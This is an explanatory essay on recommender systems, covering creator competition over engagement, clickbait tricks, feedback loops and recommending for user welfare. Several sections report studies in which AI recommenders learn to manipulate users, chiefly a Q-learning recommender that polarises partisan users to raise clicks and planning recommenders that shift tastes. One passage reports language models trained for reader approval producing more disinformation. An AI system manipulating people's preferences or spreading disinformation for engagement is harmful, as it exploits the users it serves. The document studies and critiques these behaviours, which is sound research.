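With two types of user, engagement ranking can beat random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues show this in a second example, which turns the session model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan into a contest between creators, with moreishness as the trick. Engagement is now session length. If a user could gain 1 per item elsewhere and values each item at v,

user's utility = (v − 1) × wanted items − unwanted items

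Creators must put in effort to add wanted items, but can add unwanted ones without any effort. Suppose there are two creators, and half the users value items at barely more than 1, so they tolerate almost no unwanted viewing. These users get about zero utility under every rule. The next table shows average utility across all users for two values of v in the other group, calculated from the paper's equilibrium.

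| Other group's value per item | Engagement ranking | Random | Quality ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

When the groups are similar, an item full of tricks would lose half the audience for little gain, so creators aim about 90% of their items at the fussy users. The other group gets the same items. These contain almost no tricks, and competition makes them better than the items creators make without effort when recommendations are random. Engagement ranking then achieves 95% of the welfare of quality ranking.

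When the less fussy group values items at 2, creators aim half their items at it. These items contain enough tricks to leave that group with no utility, and they always outrank the cleaner items aimed at the fussy group. The less fussy users therefore benefit only when both creators aim at the fussy group, which happens a quarter of the time. By these formulas, engagement ranking starts to do worse than random recommendations when the less fussy group values items about a third more than the fussy group does.

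When users differ, engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than quality ranking. In the retweet example, with free tricks, two creators and α = 1, if half the users tolerate almost no tricks and the other half have t = 0.5, average engagement is about 0.41 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. Under quality ranking, both creators compete for all users. Under engagement ranking, a creator who aims at the tolerant half loses the fussy half, and so has less reason to invest in quality. Sometimes both creators aim at the tolerant half, which leaves the fussy users with nothing acceptable.

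Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can draw less engagement than quality ranking when there are many sufficiently different types of users, and their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough. If all users are identical, engagement ranking always draws at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

So ranking by engagement does not necessarily maximise engagement once creators respond. In this last example, a platform that cared only about engagement and anticipated creators' reactions would rank by quality.

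### What the platform and users must know

Quality ranking is an idealised benchmark, because platforms often can't observe quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest approximating it with occasional feedback from users. They don't work out how much of the advantage would remain if that feedback were noisy, or if creators learned to game it as well.

They also assume that users can judge an item perfectly before consuming it. This is a strong assumption in a model of clickbait, which works because people can't tell what they will get. For clickbait, they reinterpret a refusal as quitting the platform. Under engagement ranking, creators invest in quality only because users might refuse their items. If users consumed whatever the platform recommended, with α = 0.5, t = 1 and γ = 0.5, both creators would put all their effort into tricks, and users would average −0.83, much worse than having no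 platform.

This assumption matters more when AI makes content easy to produce. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a platform that tests each new video on a few viewers, which measures only the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds. In its toy model, if the amount of new content triples and the added videos are all mass-produced and just pass the test, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. Easier tricks crowd out quality in this model because the test can't detect it, whereas they raised quality in the model by Immorlica and colleagues because users could refuse bad items. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) finds that when every creator can use generative AI, none strictly prefers to work by hand, and no payment scheme of the kind it studies prevents a distorted mix of content unless the AI model is perfectly trained.

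AI systems that learn from audience reactions may also discover tricks for themselves, though not necessarily the same ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated readers with posts about news articles. For one model, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. For the other, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though that model also became more popular with the readers.

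### When competition does little harm

Competition among creators reduces users' welfare only slightly if engagement and utility are the same. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, imagine a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. Users as a whole would be best off with content on both topics, but every creator might chase the larger audience. Yao and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from such competition stays below a small bound, which slowly shrinks towards zero as the platform shows each user more items.

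The result depends on three conditions. The platform must know which items suit each user, users' choices must be somewhat random, and creators must earn in proportion to the utility they provide, not just for being seen. The last condition rules out tricks, so the result doesn't contradict *Clickbait vs. Quality*. It suggests that most of the harm in that paper comes from tricks rather than from competition itself.

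Even when creators use no tricks, the best policy for a fixed catalogue may be wrong in the long run. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) find that ranking purely by relevance raises satisfaction at first but leaves less content to choose from later. Giving more exposure to items of uncertain relevance may reduce satisfaction slightly but encourages creators to produce more. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) similarly finds that the best way to tune a recommender's predictions changes when creators compete.

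*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) shows that it can be worth recommending some items that viewers would be better off skipping. The exposure motivates creators to work harder, which improves the items for everyone else who watches them. A single bad recommendation therefore doesn't prove that a recommender is misaligned.

Chen and colleagues also consider a platform funded by advertising. If it knew exactly how much each viewer valued quality and how able each creator was, it would choose the content that is best for viewers, but it would show so many advertisements that they kept none of the benefit. When viewers and creators know these things and the platform doesn't, it can't turn all of the viewers' benefit into advertising revenue, so its choice of content no longer matches what is best for them. Creators then make less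 effort and viewers engage less than when the platform has this information, and niche categories may disappear.

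## Users whose preferences change with what they are shown

Creators adapt to a recommender, and its users may too. If users' tastes change with what they see, a recommender can raise engagement either by finding items that suit them or by shifting their tastes towards the items available.

As an invented example, suppose someone watches one video every evening for ten evenings, and engagement equals their enjoyment at the time. At first they get 5 points of enjoyment from a chess video and 2 from a celebrity gossip video. Two evenings of gossip change their tastes, and from then on they get 8 points from gossip and only 1 from chess.

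A recommender that looks one evening ahead compares 5 with 2 and shows chess every evening, for a total of 50. A recommender that plans for all ten evenings shows gossip throughout, which scores 3 points less than chess on each of the first two evenings and 3 points more on each of the other eight, for a total of 68. Over four evenings the two plans tie, so a recommender gains from changing the viewer's tastes only if it plans at least five evenings ahead.

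The short-sighted recommender has no incentive to change anyone's tastes, because the benefit would come later, but it can still change them by accident. If the viewer's enjoyment of gossip had been 6 from the start, the recommender would have shown gossip on the first evening because that was the better video, and the viewer's tastes would have changed.

### Is a short horizon safer?

Short-sighted recommenders aren't always better for users, because some kinds of influence increase engagement only in the short run. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A one-step recommender always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube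 explored longer horizons.

A recommender trained only for immediate reward can also end up behaving as if it planned ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied population-based training, in which several copies of a system learn in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. A copy that happens to make its users more predictable scores better and gets copied. In their simulated news recommender, this training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving the copies between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in simple tests but not in the news simulation.

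A company that tests several versions of its feed for months and keeps the most engaging one might similarly favour versions that change users' tastes.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would discover such a strategy, which they call *user tampering*, without being instructed to look for it. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

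Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns 1 point per click. There are five kinds of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
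| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the model, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

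The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. Its inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained policy showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they had by then become much keener on. It did the same with right-wing users, but with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose tastes the simulation doesn't allow to change, mostly got centrist posts.

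Some arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender has already identified the user as strong-left. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would get only 0.7 clicks, but would raise the user's probability of clicking a left-wing post from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

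The incentive depends on how many posts are left in the session. With 30 left, starting with one right-wing post increases total expected clicks if it raises the user's later click probability by more than about 3%. The threshold rises to 19% with five posts left and 75% with two. Doing this on the last post can never increase expected clicks, so a one-step recommender, which treats every post as the last, has no incentive to do it.

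Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. The crude rule earned similar rewards, so tampering brought the platform little extra engagement here. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well. The crude rule also polarises users somewhat, since about a third of its first ten posts come from the opposing side.

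The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and use this kind of influence where it exists. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the influence into the simulation, and they describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified. The model also includes no harm to users from becoming polarised. Polarised users click more than before, so measuring welfare by clicks would count the tampering as a benefit to them.

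### Moving users to where they are easier to please

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) judges the same recommendations by several versions of the user's preferences. In its simulation, the user's taste and each item are directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

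Users are more likely to choose items close to their taste, but some choose more reliably than others. Reliability is highest for users with a taste near 270° and has a smaller peak near 80°. All users start with a taste near 130°. A recommender can get more engagement from reliable users because they seldom pick items that suit them badly.

After each set of recommendations, users expect future ones to resemble the most common items. Their tastes then tend to drift towards tastes those items would satisfy, although users also give weight to their existing tastes.

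Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over many steps. They also trained a "penalised" version of each, which gave equal weight to engagement measured by the user's current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. They used the last measure to approximate users whose tastes no recommender had influenced.

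| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Undisturbed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender moved users' tastes to around 270°. An item there scores 1 for someone whose taste has reached 270°, but −0.77 for someone whose taste is still at 130°. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but much less strongly. Most users shown random items drifted towards 80°.

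The verdict on planning therefore reverses. By users' tastes at the time, the planning recommender beats the one-step recommender by 31%. By their initial or undisturbed tastes, it is the worst of the four. Compared with its own penalised version, it is 2.21 points better by tastes at the time, 6.29 points worse by initial tastes and 5.66 points worse by undisturbed tastes. (These differences are not exactly welfare gaps, because the penalised version maximises the sum of the three measures and need not be the best on any one of them.)

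The penalised planner's engagement is 30% lower, which a company would certainly notice, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. The penalised one-step recommender did better than the unpenalised version on all three measures, including engagement.

A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The model correctly ranked the planning recommender below its penalised version but underestimated the harm. For one planning recommender, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36.

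The result depends heavily on the set-up. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a planning recommender would manipulate tastes, and they note that this may not happen in real settings. Random items are also a questionable stand-in for no influence. In the environment built by Kasirzadeh and Evans, random recommendations would show a partisan user about ten opposing posts out of 30. If the factor were 1.1, those posts would be more than enough to polarise a strong-left user fully, so the "undisturbed" user would be as polarised as one whose preferences had been tampered with.

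### Whose preferences count

The chess example shows how much the welfare gap can depend on this choice. Suppose that without the platform, the viewer would have grown bored of chess by the third evening, and from then on would have valued chess at 2 and gossip at 3.

| Tastes used to judge each evening | Chess every evening | Gossip every evening | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 50 | 68 | 0 |
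| Tastes at the start | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Tastes at the end | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Undisturbed tastes | 26 | 28 | 6 |

The engagement maximiser that plans for ten evenings shows gossip every evening. No other plan would do better judged by the viewer's tastes at the time or at the end, but chess every evening would be far better judged by their tastes at the start. The best plan by their undisturbed tastes is two evenings of chess followed by eight of gossip, which scores 34. Engagement measures enjoyment perfectly in this example, so better measurement would not settle which of these tastes to judge by.

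Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that each of these standards can fail badly. Their main example is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw enough. He would rate being shown one at −100 at first, and at +100 once influenced. Judging by his tastes at each step favours influencing him if there are at least three steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Judging by his final tastes favours it even if there is only one step. This is a problem for surveys that ask people to look back, because changing what they want can improve their answers.

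Judging recommendations by Bob's initial tastes protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if the platform first learns his tastes after he has become a believer, it will try to keep him a believer, even if he later changes his mind. Serving people's initial tastes can also lead to changes they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would keep encouraging him long after he became miserable.

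Judging a recommender by users' undisturbed tastes allows for ordinary change, but gives the recommender no credit for improving on it. If the chess viewer had learned to love opera instead of gossip, the numbers would be the same, but many people would call the planning recommender a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues similarly find that changing the details of Bob's story while keeping the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

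They also propose a cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if every version of the user would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. In the chess example, if an evening without the platform is worth zero, both chess and gossip pass, so the rule doesn't help choose between them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and conclude that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

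### Feeds that narrow by themselves

Recommendations can also narrow even when nobody's tastes change. Platforms train recommenders on past behaviour, which earlier recommendations influenced. If people click on an item partly because it was at the top of the list, the system may overestimate how much they like such items and recommend more of them.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a recommender that learns from choices its own recommendations have influenced, using 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user chose one item based on their preferences and its place in the list. The feedback loop made users behave more alike without a matching gain in utility, and repeated retraining strengthened the effect. Users who became most like everyone else tended to have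 lower relative utility. Here the system's recommendations distort the data it learns from, which is a different problem from a platform never discovering niche tastes.

A newer simulation by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach of the University of Klagenfurt, *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), compared eight personalised algorithms on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. At each of 50 steps, every user picked one item at random from 30 recommendations and rated it about 4 out of 5. The researchers then retrained the algorithms on the enlarged data.

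Popular items gained much more than they would have from random recommendations, and nearly every algorithm made consumption less diverse overall. There were two exceptions:

- NeuMF, a neural network, steadily increased diversity on MovieLens-100k, the smallest dataset.
- RP3β, a simple graph-based method, increased diversity at first on Epinions and Amazon Music, two datasets with few ratings per item. Diversity later fell on both, slowly on Epinions and more sharply on Amazon Music.

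The size of the effect also varied. BPRMF, for example, strongly favoured popular items, while iALS, the most accurate algorithm in the long run, generally favoured them only weakly. Re-ranking recommendations to favour less popular items had a lasting effect on the larger MovieLens dataset if the adjustment was strong, but often did little on Epinions.

Since users chose at random, changing tastes can't explain the narrowing. But they gave good ratings to almost anything they picked, so the algorithms rarely got a sign that a recommendation was bad. This probably makes the feedback loop stronger than it would be with real people. Holzleitner and colleagues measured accuracy, diversity and fairness to less popular items. A less diverse feed harms users only if they would have preferred what it left out.

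### Opinions that drift without a plan

Feedback loops and changing preferences can also work together. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, survey models of this kind and illustrate them with an opinion between 0 and 1 that moves towards whatever the user sees:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × stance of the content

The recommender shows content with a stance of 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content with a stance of 0 to everyone else. It drives people to the extremes even though it doesn't plan ahead. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps. Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random content weakens the drift, but by this equation, most users above 0.5 would still settle around 0.9. The random content also lowers engagement in the model, because De Pasquale and colleagues assume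 that people engage more with content they agree with.

Kasirzadeh and Evans assume nearly the opposite about how people react. In their model, opposing content polarises users, so a feed with more varied views would make partisans more extreme. A platform would need to know which assumption fits its users before choosing a remedy.

### How strong the effect is likely to be

A recommender that plans ahead gains nothing from trying to change users' tastes if those tastes are stable, and it has less incentive to try if its planning horizon is short. Such recommenders are usually built with reinforcement learning, which De Pasquale and colleagues report is still largely experimental and not widely deployed. Kasirzadeh and Evans were more worried, pointing out that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt it. Even where reinforcement learning is rare, platforms can shift tastes by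 accident or by repeatedly choosing among versions of a feed.

The effect should also be weaker for people who get most of their information elsewhere. If 80% of what shapes an opinion comes from outside the platform and has an average stance of 0.5, the user who starts at 0.55 settles at 0.6 in the opinion equation instead of 1. This protection depends on what the outside influences are. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a more varied feed may achieve little if people mainly talk to friends who already agree with them.

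In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference influence happens in practice. Some later experiments provide evidence about parts of the mechanism. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo argues that the campaign revealed high demand for the content it promoted, and the algorithm responded by recommending more of it. This is good evidence of a feedback loop with real users, but they may already have wanted that content before the campaign.

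*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that stopped a platform's recommendations from depending on users' tastes, including their taste for toxic posts. The effects were larger for users with more extreme tastes. These effects could be due only to the different posts people saw, so they don't by themselves show that tastes changed.

The phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song provides better evidence that past use changes what people want. People who were paid to cut down for three weeks were still using the apps less several weeks after the payments stopped. But this is a change in how much people use the apps, while the simulations are about changes in what they like to see there. To measure the incentive itself, a platform would have to randomly assign users to a planning or a one-step recommender, and later offer both groups the same choice of items.

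## When recommending what is best for users fails

Even a platform that knew exactly how good every item was for every user could serve people badly, because they decide for themselves what to watch. An excellent documentary does nothing for someone who scrolls past it. Real platforms also have to estimate how good items are, and they may estimate badly. Either way, users can end up worse off than with an engagement maximiser. (A true welfare optimum still cannot lose by its own measure, but a recommender that ignores refusals or relies on poor estimates isn't one.)

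### Enrichment and temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck model refusals by giving each item two numbers for each user. *Enrichment*, u, is the item's long-term value, and *temptation*, v, is the instant gratification it offers. Users pick whichever option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ runs from 0, where a person chooses on temptation alone, to 1, where they always choose what is best for them.

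The user's options include one outside option, which varies from round to round and has its own enrichment and temptation. Welfare is the enrichment of whatever the user chooses, on or off the platform, and engagement means choosing a recommended item.

Suppose λ = 0.4. The items below come from the paper's examples, but the numbers are invented. The outside option is either online gambling (u = 1, v = 8, choice score 5.2) or revising for an exam (u = 9, v = 2, choice score 4.8).

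| Recommended item | u | v | Choice score | Enrichment if the alternative is gambling | Enrichment if the alternative is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 (gambles) | 9 (revises) |
| Cat video | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 2 (watches) | 2 (watches) |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 5 (watches) | 5 (watches) |

A naive welfare recommender picks the talk, which has the highest enrichment. The gambler refuses it and gets 1. The engagement maximiser picks the cat video, which the gambler watches, for an enrichment of 2. So the engagement maximiser does better for this user than the recommender that was trying to help, and both lose to one that predicts the user's choice and recommends *MythBusters*. (The gambler would watch either video, but the cat video's higher score would also win against more tempting alternatives, so it is the safer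 choice for engagement.)

The naive recommender maximises *recommended* enrichment, when what matters to the user is *consumed* enrichment.

The talk is the best recommendation for the student who would otherwise revise, because they will ignore it, while the other two items would draw them away from revising. A platform that mistakes the gambler for a student will therefore recommend the talk, which is a worse choice for the gambler than the cat video, even if the platform has estimated every item on its own site perfectly.

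### Predicting what the user will do

The optimal rule is to recommend the item with the highest average enrichment, measured by what the user would do if shown it. If g is the chance that the user would otherwise gamble, the talk yields 9 − 8g on average, *MythBusters* yields 5 and the cat video yields 2. The talk is best when g is below one half, and *MythBusters* when g is above it. The cat video is never best, but it beats the talk when g is above seven-eighths.

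Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform gains nothing by planning more than one round ahead if it knows everything except which outside option will come up. The platform can offer a refused item again, and each offer has the same expected value until the user accepts. With a fixed number of rounds, the platform does best by always making the most valuable offer it has left.

In this model, showing several items at once can harm users but doesn't help them, because they always pick the one with the highest choice score. Adding the cat video to a page that already has *MythBusters* lowers the user's enrichment from 5 to 2, and there is no limit to how much damage one tempting item can do. This also makes learning what people like riskier for users, since a platform that tries out a diverse set of items is more likely to include one that is tempting and worthless.

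If the enrichment of outside options is independent of their choice scores, the optimal rule ranks items by

P(user picks the item) × (u − average enrichment of outside options)

This formula shows when simpler rules come close to the best one:

- Ranking by enrichment works well if users are about equally likely to pick any of the items, as long as those items are better than the alternatives.
- Ranking by clicks works well if the outside options are much worse than every item on the platform. If items have an enrichment of 9 to 11 and the alternatives average −5, picking any item gains the user 14 to 16, so it matters far more whether they pick one than which one they pick.
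- If the outside options are better than every item, the best recommendation is often one the user will refuse, and ranking by clicks does a lot of harm.

All the rules also agree if λ is close to 1, because users then choose what is good for them. The independence assumption is strained, since enrichment is part of the choice score.

### Tests on simulated users and film ratings

Platforms can't observe enrichment or temptation directly. Anwar and colleagues propose inferring them from choices and ratings together, assuming that people give enrichment at least as much weight when rating as when choosing. If the weight is 0.4 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, the rating scores are 7.75 for the talk, 5.25 for *MythBusters* and 4 for the cat video, which reverses the order by choice score. With both scores and both weights, a platform can solve for u and v. If people rated items as impulsively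 as they chose them, the two scores would be equal and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation.

The platform also needs to know the average enrichment of the outside options. Anwar and colleagues suggest short surveys about what people do elsewhere.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, with 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had a λ near 0.25 when choosing and near 0.75 when rating. Each user saw random recommendations for 25 rounds, followed by 50 rounds from one of five recommenders. The averages differed between two main scenarios:

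| | Items on the platform | Outside options, first scenario | Outside options, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| Temptation | 0 | 11.7 | −10 |
| Choice score at λ = 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −3.75 |

In the first scenario, the platform is good for people but hard to choose, like the talk competing with gambling. Ranking by clicks or by temptation alone gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by true enrichment, because it kept more of them on the platform. In the second scenario, the platform is easy to choose but worse than the alternatives. Recommenders based on clicks or ratings lowered enrichment by drawing users away from those alternatives, and ranking by enrichment did not solve the problem either.

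The proposed method did best in both scenarios, even when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past data. It also did best when the items' values followed a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. The paper presents these results as bar charts without exact figures, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

Users in the simulation saw 15 items at a time, although the proof treats each set as a single item. If the proposed method fills the list with its 15 best candidates, users may pick a tempting one further down, so the best achievable result could be higher than the method's. The long list also helps the enrichment recommender, whose users can pick the most appealing of 15 worthy items.

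A second test used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The dataset doesn't record which films the site recommended, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed plausible recommendations and treated films outside their sample as the outside options. They assumed that ratings measured only enrichment. Over 50 simulated rounds, their method beat recommenders based on ratings and on clicks. No real user received a recommendation, although they describe the result as proof that the method works for real users. The simulated users chose according to the same model that the method assumes, which gave it a considerable advantage.

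The model also suits only platforms where people pick an item from a menu, such as Netflix or YouTube's home page. When a feed plays the next video automatically, people start watching before they make any choice, so what matters is how soon they leave.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a similar idea on real people. They asked 898 participants how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42.

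In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles. Each then received one of the remaining ten as a recommendation: the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The next table compares the two kinds for the 2,504 participants whose tailored recommendations would have differed. All rows except the first and last use a seven-point scale.

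| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The recommender that served ideal preferences got fewer clicks and gave people less enjoyment, but they felt better off. It was more likely to suggest personal finance tips and less likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

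Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had declined it. This made the two groups comparable, but the answers therefore measure the value of what was recommended, not of what participants would otherwise have read. Participants who declined expected to get a random article from the same ten instead, and 60% of those offered their predicted ideal declined it.

To correct roughly for refusals, suppose people who decline an article get a score of r from whatever they read instead, and those who accept feel the same about the article as everyone else. The average "better off" score is then 0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60r for ideal preferences and 0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48r for actual ones. The ideal recommender stays ahead for any r above 0.83, which is always true on a scale from 1 to 7, but if r is 3, refusals cut its lead from 0.71 points to 0.26. On enjoyment, it is behind unless r is above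 about 5.7.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often the two recommenders disagree, because Khambatta and colleagues selected the ten articles partly for the conflicts they caused. Even so, if the groups were the same size, about four in ten people would have received the same article from both. The test was also brief, since each person received only one article. The "actual" recommender relied on what people said they wanted to read, so it is only a stand-in for one trained on clicks.

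### When the welfare measure is wrong

Khambatta and colleagues had 42 sets of answers from every participant, but their models' top choice was among a person's true top three only a little over half the time, compared with 30% for a random guess. In a test on the original participants, people gave an average ideal rating of 68 out of 100 to the articles the models picked for them, and 65 to the single article with the highest average. The researchers expect a large company with more data to do better.

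Most platforms have far fewer answers per person. POPROX, a news recommender built for research, surveys its readers weekly about their experience, with one question per topic. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025), very few readers respond, and the team is considering whether to reward them for responding. Platforms usually make up for missing answers by predicting them from behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, uses a small number of questionnaires to guide a ranking model that also learns from clicks, views, likes and skips. But behaviour that misleads an engagement maximiser can also mislead a model that predicts satisfaction from it.

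More survey answers won't help if the people who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video, and 9,000 of them would rate it 2 out of 5 while the other 1,000 would rate it 5. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the survey, the average answer is about 3.6, although the true average is 2.3. The platform would then rank this video above one that everybody rates 3. It can correct the error by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond, but only if it can tell who they are. It can do this easily if the enthusiasts are subscribers to a channel. If they differ from other viewers only in how much they liked the video, the platform can't tell which viewers are less likely to respond. Paying people to answer may help in that case, by bringing in viewers who don't feel strongly.

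People can also be wrong about themselves. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution, because people often know that they prefer something but not why. It recommends predicting several things together, including survey answers, search queries, the mood of the content and how quickly people interact with it. The platform must still decide which signals to trust when they conflict.

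A platform can also misjudge what users will get out of an item. The sleep reminders Luo studied were short videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed, which the platform ranked higher between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose, and Luo attributes this to viewers responding to the celebrities. Luo regards the extra celebrity content they saw afterwards as a better match to their tastes, but the campaign failed for anyone who wanted to sleep.

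### Saying nothing when unsure

A recommender can also deal with poor estimates by recommending less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a city in which 250 people choose somewhere to go after work. Utility is the enjoyment of the outing minus the burden of getting there. A standard recommender ranks places by signals such as popularity, relevance and proximity. Two modified versions remove places that fail a welfare test, and make no suggestion if none are left. The first keeps a place only if the outing is likely enough to be worthwhile, and the second only if the traveller is unlikely to miss out on a much better outing.

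| Recommender | Average utility | Outings not worth the trip | Travellers worse off than without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least 60% likely to be worthwhile | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Full knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The tests close about half the gap between the standard recommender and the one with full knowledge. (Uğurel and Yabe say two-thirds, but that doesn't match their figures.) A recommender that requires 90% confidence is too cautious and loses the benefit, because it never suggests anything and leaves people with their own choices and an average of 0.052. A limit on expected regret works best when it is fairly loose.

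Some of the improvement probably comes from counting travel costs properly, which the standard recommender doesn't do, rather than from staying silent. The travellers are also synthetic, and their behaviour has not been checked against data on individuals. Silence is less useful on a video feed, where the platform has to show something, although it could show a chronological list or accounts the user follows.

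### Is it paternalistic?

A recommender that overrides people's clicks for their own good can be criticised as paternalistic. The student in the earlier example would choose *MythBusters* if it were on the page, but the optimal recommender leaves it out and shows a talk that it predicts the student will ignore.

Anwar and colleagues call their approach similar in spirit to *libertarian paternalism*, the idea that institutions should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But they deny that it is paternalistic. They argue that enrichment and temptation both belong to the user, so a platform that ranks by clicks also favours one over the other. They suggest offering users a choice at the start between their recommender and one based on engagement, and predict that everyone would pick theirs.

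The offer is a good answer to the charge, but the prediction assumes that people will choose with their long-term interests in mind. Someone who comes home tired and wants to be entertained might sensibly pick the engagement maximiser. If people can switch at any moment, they may still give in to temptation, but preventing them from switching would hold those who change their minds to a choice they no longer want.

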